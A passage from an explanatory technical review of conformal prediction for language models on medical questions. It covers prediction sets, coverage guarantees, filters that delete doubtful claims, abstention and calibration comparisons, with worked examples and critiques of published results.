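$$s(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} p_{(j)}(x)$$

Here $p_{(j)}(x)$ is the $j$-th largest probability for question $x$, and $r$ is the rank of option $y$. The threshold comes from the calibration scores as before. The proof of coverage doesn't change, because it works for any score.

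The 0.58 in the earlier example applies only to LAC scores, so this example uses an invented APS threshold of 0.85. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the set includes the option that takes the total past the threshold. The chlamydia question still gets one option, because 0.90 is already above 0.85. The question whose top two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45 gets two. The hardest question, which had an empty set earlier, now gets the longest list, as a doctor would expect. It gets three options because 0.40 + 0.30 is below the threshold and adding 0.20 takes the total past it.

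APS usually needs larger sets than LAC, which has the smallest average set size. But LAC tends to fall below the coverage target on hard groups of questions and exceed it on easy ones. In simulations where Romano and colleagues supplied the true probabilities, APS kept coverage close to 90% even in the worst-covered part of the data, while the alternatives fell clearly below 90% there. The APS sets were only slightly larger.

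The original version of APS decides at random whether to include the last option, so that coverage doesn't exceed the target. A doctor who entered the same case twice could get two different shortlists, which would be hard to explain to a patient. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies both LAC and APS to medical questions with a 90% coverage target.

### Coverage is an average over patients

The guarantee says nothing about any particular kind of patient. Suppose a hospital has 900 common cases and 100 rare ones, and the sets contain the right diagnosis in 92% of the common cases and 72% of the rare ones. Overall coverage is

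$$0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.90$$

so the hospital meets its 90% target, although the sets miss more than a quarter of the rare diagnoses. Angelopoulos and Bates give an even more extreme example, in which the sets always cover the 90% of people in one group and never cover the 10% in another.

Exam questions show a milder version of this. With a target of 90%, Mariya found that coverage for Qwen's English answers after temperature scaling ranged from 81% to 96% across subjects with at least 30 questions. Microbiology had the lowest coverage, but it had only 74 questions, so chance may explain part of the shortfall. Testoni and Calixto also report coverage and set size for each medical specialty, and any hospital considering the method should do the same.

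### A set with one option

It is tempting to read a single diagnosis in a "90%" set as 90% likely to be right. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show why this is wrong for questions with two possible answers. A set with both answers can't miss, and an empty set always does. The remaining misses must all come from the sets with one answer, so their error rate is

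$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one answer}) = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{one answer})}$$

Suppose a system with a target error rate of 10% answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It returns both answers 600 times, one answer 400 times, and no empty sets. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so the roughly 100 misses all fall among the 400 single answers. A doctor who acted only on the single answers would be wrong about 25% of the time, two and a half times the target rate.

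This formula doesn't need the right answers to the new questions, so a hospital can estimate the error rate by counting how many sets are empty and how many contain one answer. The estimate is approximate when the threshold comes from a fixed calibration set, as in split conformal prediction, and it improves as that set grows.

With four options, sets of two or three can also omit the correct answer, so the formula no longer gives an exact error rate. A set with all four options can't omit it, so the smaller sets must do so more than 10% of the time for the average to be 10%. In Mariya's study, Qwen's one-option sets were right 83.8% of the time on English questions with unadjusted probabilities and 86.7% after temperature scaling. On Arabic questions, the figures were 70.8% and 78.1%.

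Kumar and colleagues had better results. In most subjects, LLaMA-13B's one-option sets were right close to 90% of the time. The model's original probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.07 depending on the subject, compared with 0.386 for Qwen on the English questions. Calibration may explain part of the difference, since temperature scaling improved Qwen's one-option sets. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size, which would reveal the problem with one-option sets before a doctor relied on them.

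### Coverage depends on the calibration sample

The ranking argument averages over all the calibration samples that a hospital might have drawn. In practice it draws one, sets the threshold and keeps it, and the long-run coverage with that threshold may be above or below the target. If there are no ties, this coverage follows a known distribution:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

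The brackets mean rounding down. With a 90% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points for 100 calibration questions and about 1 point for 1,000. The worked example has only nine questions and an 80% target, which gives a standard deviation of 12 points, so the real coverage could easily be 65% or 90%.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration questions, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. Even then, nearly half of all calibration samples give a threshold with coverage below 90%, because the guarantee applies to the average coverage across calibration samples. A hospital that needs to be confident of at least 90% coverage has to set its target slightly higher.

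Coverage also varies a good deal in tests on exam questions. Some subjects in Kumar and colleagues' study had only about 50 calibration questions, which implies a standard deviation in coverage of about 4 points. They averaged over 100 random splits to reduce this noise, but a hospital would use only one threshold. For a single split with about 700 calibration questions, Mariya estimated a 95% interval of 86.0% to 93.5% for Qwen's coverage on English questions. This interval also includes noise from the limited number of test questions.

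### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A hospital can protect patients with rare conditions by using Mondrian conformal prediction, which sorts the calibration questions into groups, such as specialties, and computes a separate threshold for each. Each new question uses its own group's threshold. The ranking argument then applies within each group, so every group gets at least the target coverage on average, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves. In the example with 900 common and 100 rare cases, the rare cases would get their own threshold and larger sets, and their expected coverage would rise from 72% to at least 90%.

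The hospital must fix the groups in advance and know which one a patient belongs to before it has the diagnosis. That works for groups based on age or specialty, but not for a group such as "patients who turn out to have cancer". For groups defined by the diagnosis, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant that compares the score of each possible diagnosis with a separate threshold for that diagnosis. The variant requires a fixed list of diagnoses, so it doesn't suit exam questions, where the meaning of option B changes from one question to the next.

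Dividing the data also leaves fewer calibration cases for each threshold, and the rare conditions that most need their own threshold have the fewest. The groups in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) had between 32 and 355 calibration cases. For a 90% target, the formula above gives coverage a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.6 in the largest. A hospital that wanted 1,000 calibration questions in each of 20 specialties would need 20,000 questions with checked answers.

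Having more groups also makes it more likely that coverage falls below the target in at least one. Suppose a hospital uses a stricter procedure that gives each specialty a 95% probability of having at least 90% coverage. With 20 specialties and independent samples, the probability that at least one falls short is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) criticizes separate thresholds for this reason and corrects for it by dividing the permitted risk of failure among the groups. With 20 specialties, each could have only a 0.25% chance of falling short instead of 5%, which requires larger prediction sets or more data.

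Dividing patients into ever smaller groups can't produce a guarantee for each individual patient. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that, without further assumptions, no method can give one and still be informative when cases are described by continuous measurements. If a kind of patient is so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains none, the calibration data would look the same whatever the right answer was for that patient. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for such a patient would therefore have to include each possible answer at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to ordinary patients, because the exact combination of measurements in a new case won't have appeared before. Written case histories raise the same difficulty because they almost never repeat exactly.

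### Building sets without token probabilities

Conformal prediction can use any score, so it doesn't need token probabilities. The score can instead be based on the share of runs that choose each option. If a model picks the right answer to a calibration question in 14 of 20 runs, that question gets a score of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A probability that the model states for every option would also work.

Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested whether the frequency of each sampled answer could replace probabilities that a model does not reveal. They drew 20 answers per question at a generation temperature of 1 from each of six open-weight models, on four question sets that included MedMCQA and MedQA. In all eight subjects they examined, the share of questions whose prediction set left out the correct answer, averaged over 100 random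 splits, stayed within the chosen error rate. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) builds sets from sampled frequencies in much the same way.

Yang and Liu also compared how well the entropy of the sampled answers and of the token probabilities predicted errors. On MedMCQA, the average AUROC was 0.626 for sampling and 0.618 for token probabilities. On MedQA, it was 0.598 for sampling and 0.599 for token probabilities. Their conclusion that sampling generally works better seems too strong. Their models answered with a single token, so the share of the 20 runs that gave an answer is just a noisy estimate of that token's probability and can't contain more information about the answer. Sampling has a clearer advantage with reasoning models, because it covers more than one chain of reasoning.

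Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result when they compared token probabilities with sampling in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. They tested four small models on MedMCQA, MedQA and MMLU, again with 20 sampled answers, and token probabilities had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest gap was on MMLU, where Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.778 with token probabilities and 0.621 with sampling.

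A more serious problem is that, with a 90% target, their average prediction set contained all four options in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set. For Qwen2.5-3B on MedMCQA, the average stayed at 4.00 options up to an error rate of 30%, then dropped to 1.45 at 40%.

The likely reason is that 20 runs can produce only 21 different scores. An option that never appears in the runs has a score of 1. If the right answer is absent from all 20 runs on more than 10% of the calibration questions, a 90% target raises the threshold to 1, and every option passes. The sudden drop for Qwen2.5-3B suggests that the right answer was absent from all 20 runs on between 30% and 40% of the MedMCQA questions. This is plausible because small models often repeat the same letter when they answer without reasoning. The model's sets never missed at the 90% target because they included every option.

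Ke and colleagues conclude that their method consistently achieved the chosen error rates, but their figures don't match this conclusion. At a chosen error rate of 10% on MedMCQA, the two Llama models' prediction sets left out the right answer on 13% to 20% of the questions. Chance can't explain a rate of 20% with about 1,000 calibration questions. The results for Llama-3.2-3B are also hard to reconcile with each other, because its average set is listed as containing all four options, and a set of all four always includes the right answer. The guarantee is a theorem, so an error in the code or the reporting seems more likely than a failure of the method.

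Some systems build their sets only from the answers that appeared in the runs. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) points out that such a set depends on a finite number of samples. If the right answer is missing from all of them, no threshold can put it in the set. A model that gives the right answer at least once on only 85% of questions therefore can't reach 90% coverage. More runs would help, but 20 runs on each of 1,000 calibration questions already take 20,000 calls to the model, and the hospital would have to repeat them whenever a new model or prompt changed the scores.

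## Can a free-text answer or a numerical estimate carry such a guarantee?

Doctors rarely ask multiple-choice questions. If a doctor asks what is causing a patient's pain on urination, the model may reply with a phrase or with several paragraphs, and the multiple-choice method no longer works. Calibration requires the score of the right answer, but a right answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. For each new question, the method would also have to compare every possible answer with the threshold, and the number of possible answers is unlimited.

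Researchers have tried collecting several answers until the set probably contains a good one, deleting doubtful claims from a single answer, and withholding the whole answer. All three use thresholds set from past cases with known answers, and all three assume that new cases resemble the past ones.

### Sampling until the set probably holds a good answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, generate answers one at a time and calibrate when to stop:

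1. Sample a new answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Stop if confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. Otherwise, return to step 1.

A simplified case shows how many samples this might take. If every sample had the same independent probability $p$ of being acceptable, then $k$ samples would all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Keeping this at or below an error rate $\epsilon$ requires

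$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \epsilon}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

samples. With $p = 0.4$ and an error rate of 10%, that is five.

In practice $p$ is unknown and differs between questions. Quach and colleagues therefore try many combinations of the three thresholds (for quality, similarity and stopping) on calibration cases and keep only those that pass a statistical test. Suppose one combination fails to produce an acceptable answer on 4 of 100 cases. If its true failure rate were 10%, it would fail on four or fewer cases only 2.4% of the time, so it passes at the 5% level. With five failures the corresponding probability is 5.8%, and the combination doesn't pass. To avoid accepting a bad combination by luck, they test the combinations in a fixed order and stop at the first one that doesn't pass.

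The resulting guarantee has two parts:

$$P\Bigl(P\bigl(\text{the set holds an acceptable answer}\mid \text{calibration data}\bigr) \ge 1-\epsilon\Bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, as in the paper's experiments, a hospital can be 95% confident that the thresholds it has chosen reach the target. Ordinary split conformal prediction guarantees the target only on average over calibration samples.

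In the medical test, a small model wrote reports on chest X-rays. A report was acceptable if CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels from radiology reports, gave it exactly the same labels as the radiologist's report. The average failure rate never exceeded the target, but a doctor who receives several reports still has to work out which one is right.

As with sampled multiple-choice answers, the lowest achievable error rate depends on how often none of the samples is right. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate this limit from the calibration questions before choosing a threshold. They tested five open-weight models on six sets of questions, including MedQA and MedMCQA without the answer options. Coverage typically missed the target when the requested error rate was below the limit, and met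 it or came close when the rate was above the limit. Drawing more samples lowered the limit, but each extra sample helped less.

The limit also depends on what counts as a right answer. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if a program scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.7 or more. A lower cut-off makes more targets achievable without improving the model's answers.

### Deleting doubtful claims

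*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that makes a single answer less specific. A language model splits the answer into claims, and each claim receives a confidence score. The system deletes the claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a new text. For example, if an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, a threshold of 0.60 leaves the first three.

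The threshold comes from past answers whose claims someone has checked. Each of these answers contributes one number, the score of its highest-scoring false claim:

$$s_i = \max\{\,f(c) : c \text{ is a false claim in answer } i\,\}$$

Here $f(c)$ is the score of claim $c$. Deleting every claim that scores no higher than the answer's highest-scoring false claim is just enough to remove all the false claims from that answer. An answer with no false claims contributes the lowest possible score.

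Suppose nine calibration answers contribute 0, 0, 0.12, 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.85. For an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth smallest value, 0.60, and the system keeps only claims that score above it. By the same ranking argument as for multiple-choice questions, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer scores 0.60 or less at least 80% of the time, so the filter removes every false claim at least that often.

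This means that at least 80% of filtered answers contain no false claims, not that 80% of claims are true. An empty answer counts as a success, so if a filter with a 90% target emptied half of all answers, up to 20% of the remaining answers could contain a false claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three non-medical datasets. For short biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of answers without false claims from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. The best way to score claims was to generate five more answers and count how many supported each claim.

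### How much of a medical answer survives?

The filter deletes much more from medical answers. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to several thousand health questions. With a 90% target and Mohri and Hashimoto's score, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. A weighted combination of four scores, with weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible, raised this to 39%. With a perfect score, the filter would delete only false claims, so much of the loss comes from true claims with low scores.

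One question was how often a person needs a shingles vaccine. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer covered the recommended age, the two doses and the interval between them. Meeting the 90% target required deleting almost all of this answer, but a 63% target allowed nearly all of it to be kept.

Cherian and colleagues therefore let the target probability vary with the question. They use part of the data to learn, for each kind of question, the highest target that still keeps at least 70% of the claims. The system then shows the filtered answer with that probability, which ranged from 50% to 85%. They also vary the threshold, using a regression on the calibration answers to estimate how high a false claim is likely to score, given features of the question and answer.

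For the stated probability $p(X)$ to be useful, it has to be accurate for particular kinds of question as well as overall. The method ensures that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{\text{no false claim remains}\} - p(X)\bigr)\bigr] = 0$$

for every group that the hospital specifies in advance, where $g(X)$ is 1 if question $X$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. A group could be all questions about medicines with a stated probability between 60% and 65%. The share of these answers without false claims would then equal their average stated probability. In the tests, the stated probabilities closely matched the observed rates.

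This is more informative than a nearly empty answer, but a stated probability of 63% means that more than a third of such answers contain an unsupported claim. A doctor who will check the answer anyway may accept that error rate, but it would be hard to justify in advice sent straight to a patient.

An experiment on biographies suggests why the groups matter. With a single threshold, errors were more common in biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. The adaptive version corrected this by deleting more from those biographies. Answers about rare diseases might need similar treatment.

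A hospital could instead tolerate a few errors and limit the share of false claims among those it keeps. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) includes this target in its experiments on medical questions. This limit is harder to guarantee because a stricter filter can increase the share of false claims. In the five-claim example, if only the claim with a score of 0.70 is false, filtering raises that share from one in five to one in three. Many conformal methods, including Cherian and colleagues', assume that deleting more claims never increases the error.

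*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) apply the filter to systems that search for evidence in several steps. Stricter targets still tend to leave fewer claims, and sometimes none, even when the model has documents to work from.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found that strict targets left many answers empty, on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of answers without errors fell below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. In their tests, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large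 language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Who decides that a claim is true?

The guarantee is only as good as the labels on the calibration answers. In Cherian and colleagues' study, a claim was classified as true if GPT-3.5 Turbo found support for it in a reference answer, and many of the reference answers were generated by a language model. A claim labelled true could therefore be medically wrong, and a correct claim could be labelled false because the reference didn't mention it.

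Human labels can be poor too. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research, so they checked the claims themselves using Google. They accepted subjective claims along with factual ones. That may be harmless in a biography, but "this drug is well tolerated" is a subjective claim that could affect a prescription.

Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the judge is too strict, meaning that it rejects some good answers but never accepts a bad one. Strictness does lead to larger sets or, for a claim filter, more deleted text. A judge that accepts bad answers breaks the guarantee. If 90% of filtered answers pass the judge, but 5% of all filtered answers pass only because the judge missed a false claim, then only 85% pass and are free of false claims.

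Automatic checks of correctness can accept dangerous errors. To decide whether individual sentences in the X-ray reports were correct, Quach and colleagues used a measure of word overlap with a cut-off of 0.4. "There is mild pulmonary edema" and "There is no pulmonary edema" share four of their five words in the same order, an overlap of 0.8, so either sentence would count as a match for the other even though they report opposite findings.

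Even a perfect judge wouldn't make the filter safe, because deleting a true claim can also do harm. Suppose an answer recommends ibuprofen for a patient's pain and adds that people with kidney disease should avoid it. If the warning scores 0.55 and the recommendation 0.90, a threshold of 0.60 removes only the warning. Every remaining claim is true, so the answer counts as a success, but a patient with kidney disease could be worse off than with the original text.

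Chen, Chen and colleagues propose measuring whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question, which would detect some of these losses. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) aims to guarantee that a summary keeps the important content. A medical filter probably needs both kinds of guarantee, or at least a rule against deleting a warning while keeping the advice it qualifies.

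### Withholding the whole answer

Conformal abstention avoids this problem by showing an answer in full or not at all. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer an uncertainty score and shows the answer only if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to its own words. The user sets the threshold by choosing how often the system should answer. If it should answer about half of all questions, the threshold is roughly the median score of the calibration answers.

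Xu and colleagues then derive a lower limit on the accuracy of the answers shown:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{shown}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the chosen answer rate, $c$ is the number of the $n$ calibration questions that the model got right, and $1-\beta$ is roughly the share of those right answers that fall below the threshold. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the system shows half of the answers, including 450 of the right ones. The limit is 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.501, or about 90%. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the system would show only about 300 right answers, and the limit would be 60%, the same as the model's overall accuracy.

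The derivation treats accuracy on the calibration questions, $c/n$, as the model's true accuracy. With a small calibration set this is only an estimate, so the limit on accuracy is less reliable than the one on how often the system answers. The user also can't choose the accuracy directly. Xu and colleagues' method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared across six datasets, but at 75%, a quarter of the answers shown were wrong on average.

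An earlier conformal method limits the probability that the system both answers and is wrong. The error rate among the answers it gives can be much higher than that limit, as with one-option sets.

### Better scores

A better score can't strengthen the guarantee, but it can reduce how much a system has to delete, withhold or add. Some recent methods compute the score partly from the model's internal workings. Xu and colleagues combine perplexity with measures of how strongly the parts of the network that store facts influence the answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* compares how predictable an answer is with and without the question, at every layer of the network, and averages the result with the answer's frequency among repeated samples. Its score gave a better balance between set size and error rate than scores based only on the output, most clearly when the calibration and test questions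 came from different subjects. The paper notes that the formal guarantee still doesn't hold in that case.

The wording of a question can also change the score. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, train a small classifier on the model's internal state and average its predictions over several rewordings of each question. On seven multiple-choice datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, the prediction sets were up to two to four times smaller than with raw probabilities. The classifier produced most of this reduction, while the rewordings mainly made the sets more stable. The method needs a fixed list of options, so it would have to change considerably to work on free text.

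Users of commercial models usually can't see these internal signals, but they may not lose much. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 papers on conformal prediction for language models. Methods without token probabilities tended to have smaller prediction sets and coverage closer to the target, especially on open-ended questions, although the reviewers had expected them to do worse. This may be because repeated answers show whether the meaning is stable, while token probabilities also depend on the wording, but the review can't establish this as the cause.

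### Intervals around numbers

Numerical estimates are easier, because the distance between an estimate and the truth is an obvious score. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's estimate for past case $i$ and $y_i$ is the true value, the score is the size of the error, or residual:

$$s_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

The threshold $\hat{q}$ comes from these scores in the same way as for multiple-choice questions, and the interval for a new case runs from $\hat{y} - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{y} + \hat{q}$.

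Suppose a language model reads patients' notes and estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease that a standard calculator would give. On nine past patients, its errors were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 and 9 percentage points. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth smallest error, 4 points. If the model estimates a risk of 12% for a new patient, the interval is 8% to 16%. For 90% coverage, the threshold is 9 points and the interval is 3% to 21%.

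This interval is built to contain the calculator's result, which may differ from the patient's true risk. Nobody can observe that risk, only whether the patient becomes ill. An interval built from that outcome instead, coded as 0% or 100%, is useless. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk for every patient, and 20% of them become ill. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but the error is 20 points for each healthy patient and 80 for each ill one. For 90% coverage the threshold is 80 points, so the interval runs from 0% to 100%. For the risk of a yes-or-no event, checking calibration within groups of patients is more useful.

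Residual intervals suit quantities that doctors can later measure, such as a blood level or the length of a hospital stay. Their main weakness is that every patient gets an interval of the same width. One remedy is to divide each error by a measure of how difficult the case is, such as the spread of repeated estimates. If the threshold for this ratio is 2, a patient whose estimates have a spread of one day gets an interval of plus or minus two days, and one with a spread of four days gets plus or minus eight.

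How the difficulty measure is learned affects which cases the intervals cover. Cherian and colleagues compared two ways of learning one on synthetic data where some cases varied much more than others. The method that had to meet the coverage target only on average sometimes gave shorter intervals, but its coverage of the most variable cases was extremely poor. Requiring accurate coverage across different kinds of case brought coverage close to the target throughout. In another synthetic test, they capped the length of the intervals and let the stated probability fall instead, much as they did for medical text. The stated probabilities closely tracked the true coverage.

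## Which method does best on the same medical questions?

No one seems to have tested temperature scaling, ensembles and conformal prediction together on the same medical questions, but two studies come close. Testoni and Calixto compared token probabilities, stated confidence, repeated answers and conformal sets, but not temperature scaling. Mariya applied temperature scaling and conformal prediction to the same outputs but ran each question only once, so there were no repeated answers to compare. Their results suggest that the best method depends on whether a hospital wants to find errors, estimate how likely an error is, or get a shortlist of possible answers.

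### Ten models and eleven specialties

Testoni and Calixto used 1,810 questions with four options each. Of these, 870 came from MedQA and MedMCQA, with 145 in each of six common specialties such as cardiology and pediatrics. The other 940 came from practice exams in five less-studied fields, including clinical psychology and speech-language pathology. Each of ten open-weight models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, wrote short answers that began with the letter of an option.

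To measure semantic entropy, the researchers had each model answer every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen. Reordering the options helps expose guesses, because a model that tends to pick the third option regardless of its content will give different answers from run to run.

Semantic entropy had the best overall combination of discrimination and calibration. The table gives the results for two reasoning models on the six common specialties.

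| Score | Runs | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Features of the reasoning trace | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

The large gap between 0.66 and 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1-70B doesn't show that repeated answers work better than the probability of the answer letter, because Testoni and Calixto calculated token probabilities over all the words of the final answer. Bentegeac and colleagues had found those probabilities less informative than the letter's alone. For a reasoning model, the letter might not have done much better, since its probability reflects only one chain of reasoning.

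The reasoning-trace score needs only one run. It uses the length of the trace, the number of self-directed questions in it, and the number of times "Wait" appears. Testoni and Calixto fitted a linear regression on 40% of the questions to predict from these counts whether the answer was right, then tested it on the rest. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the score came fairly close to semantic entropy with about a tenth of the computation. For s1.1-32B, it ranked answers no better than the probability of the whole answer did.

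The score's very low ECE is partly due to an unfair advantage, because it was the only one of the four fitted to labelled answers. Platt scaling would probably have improved the others too. The regression also has to be fitted separately for each model. More uses of "Wait" were associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1-70B but with right answers in s1.1-32B, after controlling for the other two counts.

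No model was best everywhere. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% versus 85%) but worse calibrated. On questions about procedures, the biomedical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate but had the worst calibration and discrimination.

Testoni and Calixto also tried semantic entropy on three OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 got 88% to 90% of questions right in the six common specialties, but semantic entropy's AUROC was only about 0.75 in four of them. It was 0.84 in pediatrics and 0.90 in cardiology. With roughly 15 errors per specialty, these differences could be due to chance, but the low AUROCs fit the other evidence that a stronger model often repeats the errors it still makes.

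The figures for speech-language pathology need checking. GPT-4.1 got 31% of these questions right, and its AUROC of 0.50 means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score should therefore be at least 0.21, yet the average of its ECE and Brier score was reported as 0.016. All ten open models also scored between 27% and 35%, including some that got over 90% in clinical psychology, so the answer key may be faulty.

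### Why one model missed its coverage target

Testoni and Calixto built conformal sets for three models on the common specialties, using 20 runs per question and a coverage target of 90%.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 85.5% | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| Average options in the set | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| Most common answer is right | 82.7% | 89.7% | 79.9% |
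| Right answer appears at least once | 95.4% | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| Runs an option needs to enter the set | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The sets are useful for OpenBioLLM. They contain the right answer ten percentage points more often than the model's most common answer is right, with only 0.4 extra options on average. Llama-3.1-70B's sets add less than three points and miss the target in every specialty.

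The study's appendix shows that Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer in at least one of 20 runs on 95.4% of the questions, so right answers missing from every run did not cause this shortfall. On about 10% of the questions, the model gave the right answer in only one to six runs, and the threshold of seven excluded that answer.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The threshold came from 1,920 calibration questions, 320 per specialty. With that many calibration questions and 870 test questions, coverage should vary by only about 1.2 percentage points around the target, but it fell 4.5 points short.

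Testoni and Calixto attribute the small sets to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. Overconfidence alone can't make coverage fall below the guarantee, because equal overconfidence on the calibration questions would have loosened the threshold. A difference between the two sets of questions is the more likely cause, since the calibration questions came from a separate validation set. The right answer must have appeared in at least seven runs on about 90% of the calibration questions, but it did so on only 85.5% of the test questions. Comparing the model's accuracy on the two sets would test this explanation, but it wouldn't show why OpenBioLLM met its target almost exactly on the same questions.

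### Scaling and conformal sets on the same outputs

Mariya's study gives a cleaner comparison, because every method started from the same option probabilities. It covered 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench, which have four to six options. The Arabic questions are not translations of the English ones, so differences between the two columns for each model may be unrelated to language. Both models have only about 7 billion parameters, and Mariya compressed them to run on a single small graphics card. Exam results from models this small are weak evidence of how a leading model would do in a clinic, but the way the methods interact should carry over better than the figures.

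In each of 100 random splits, a quarter of the questions were used to fit the temperature, another quarter to choose the conformal threshold, and the remaining half to test the prediction sets. The ECE after scaling comes from a separate series of 20 half-and-half splits.

| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.1% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
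| Fitted temperature | 8.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| ECE before scaling | 0.386 | 0.486 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
| Coverage after scaling (target 90%) | 90.5% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Options per set before scaling | 2.51 | 3.25 | 3.36 | 3.63 |
| Options per set after scaling | 2.51 | 3.26 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but hardly changed the size of the prediction sets, because the conformal threshold depends on the order of the scores, which scaling mostly preserves. Suppose that, in a two-option question, the set includes any option with a probability of at least 0.01. At a temperature of 3, a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.18, and the threshold also moves to 0.18, so the set includes the same options as before. With four or more options, scaling changes the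 order of a few scores, so the sets are nearly the same but not identical.

Temperature scaling made the prediction sets more even in size. For Qwen in English, the share of sets with one option fell from 30% to 23%, and the share with all four fell from 33% to 25%.

In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) found the same thing on images with LAC, the score Mariya used. On CIFAR-100, scaling changed one network's average LAC set from 1.62 to 1.57 categories. With APS, which adds up probabilities until they reach a total, the average grew from 5.31 to 9.14. Scaling spreads probability over the unlikely categories, so it can take more of them to reach the total. But coverage of the worst-covered categories also moved closer to the target. Sets have much less room to grow on a four-option exam question, but the effect could be large for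 a hospital that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses.

Scaling made Jais well calibrated by flattening its probabilities until they matched its low accuracy. In one Arabic test split, 98% of the questions fell into two groups, one with an average scaled confidence of 27% and the other 33%. The model was right on 24% of the first group and 35% of the second. A doctor would see roughly the same number next to almost every answer, as with Model A in the two-model example. Qwen's scaled confidence in English was much more informative. Its lowest sizeable group averaged 36% confidence and was right 32% of the time, while the highest averaged 83% and was right 92% of the time.

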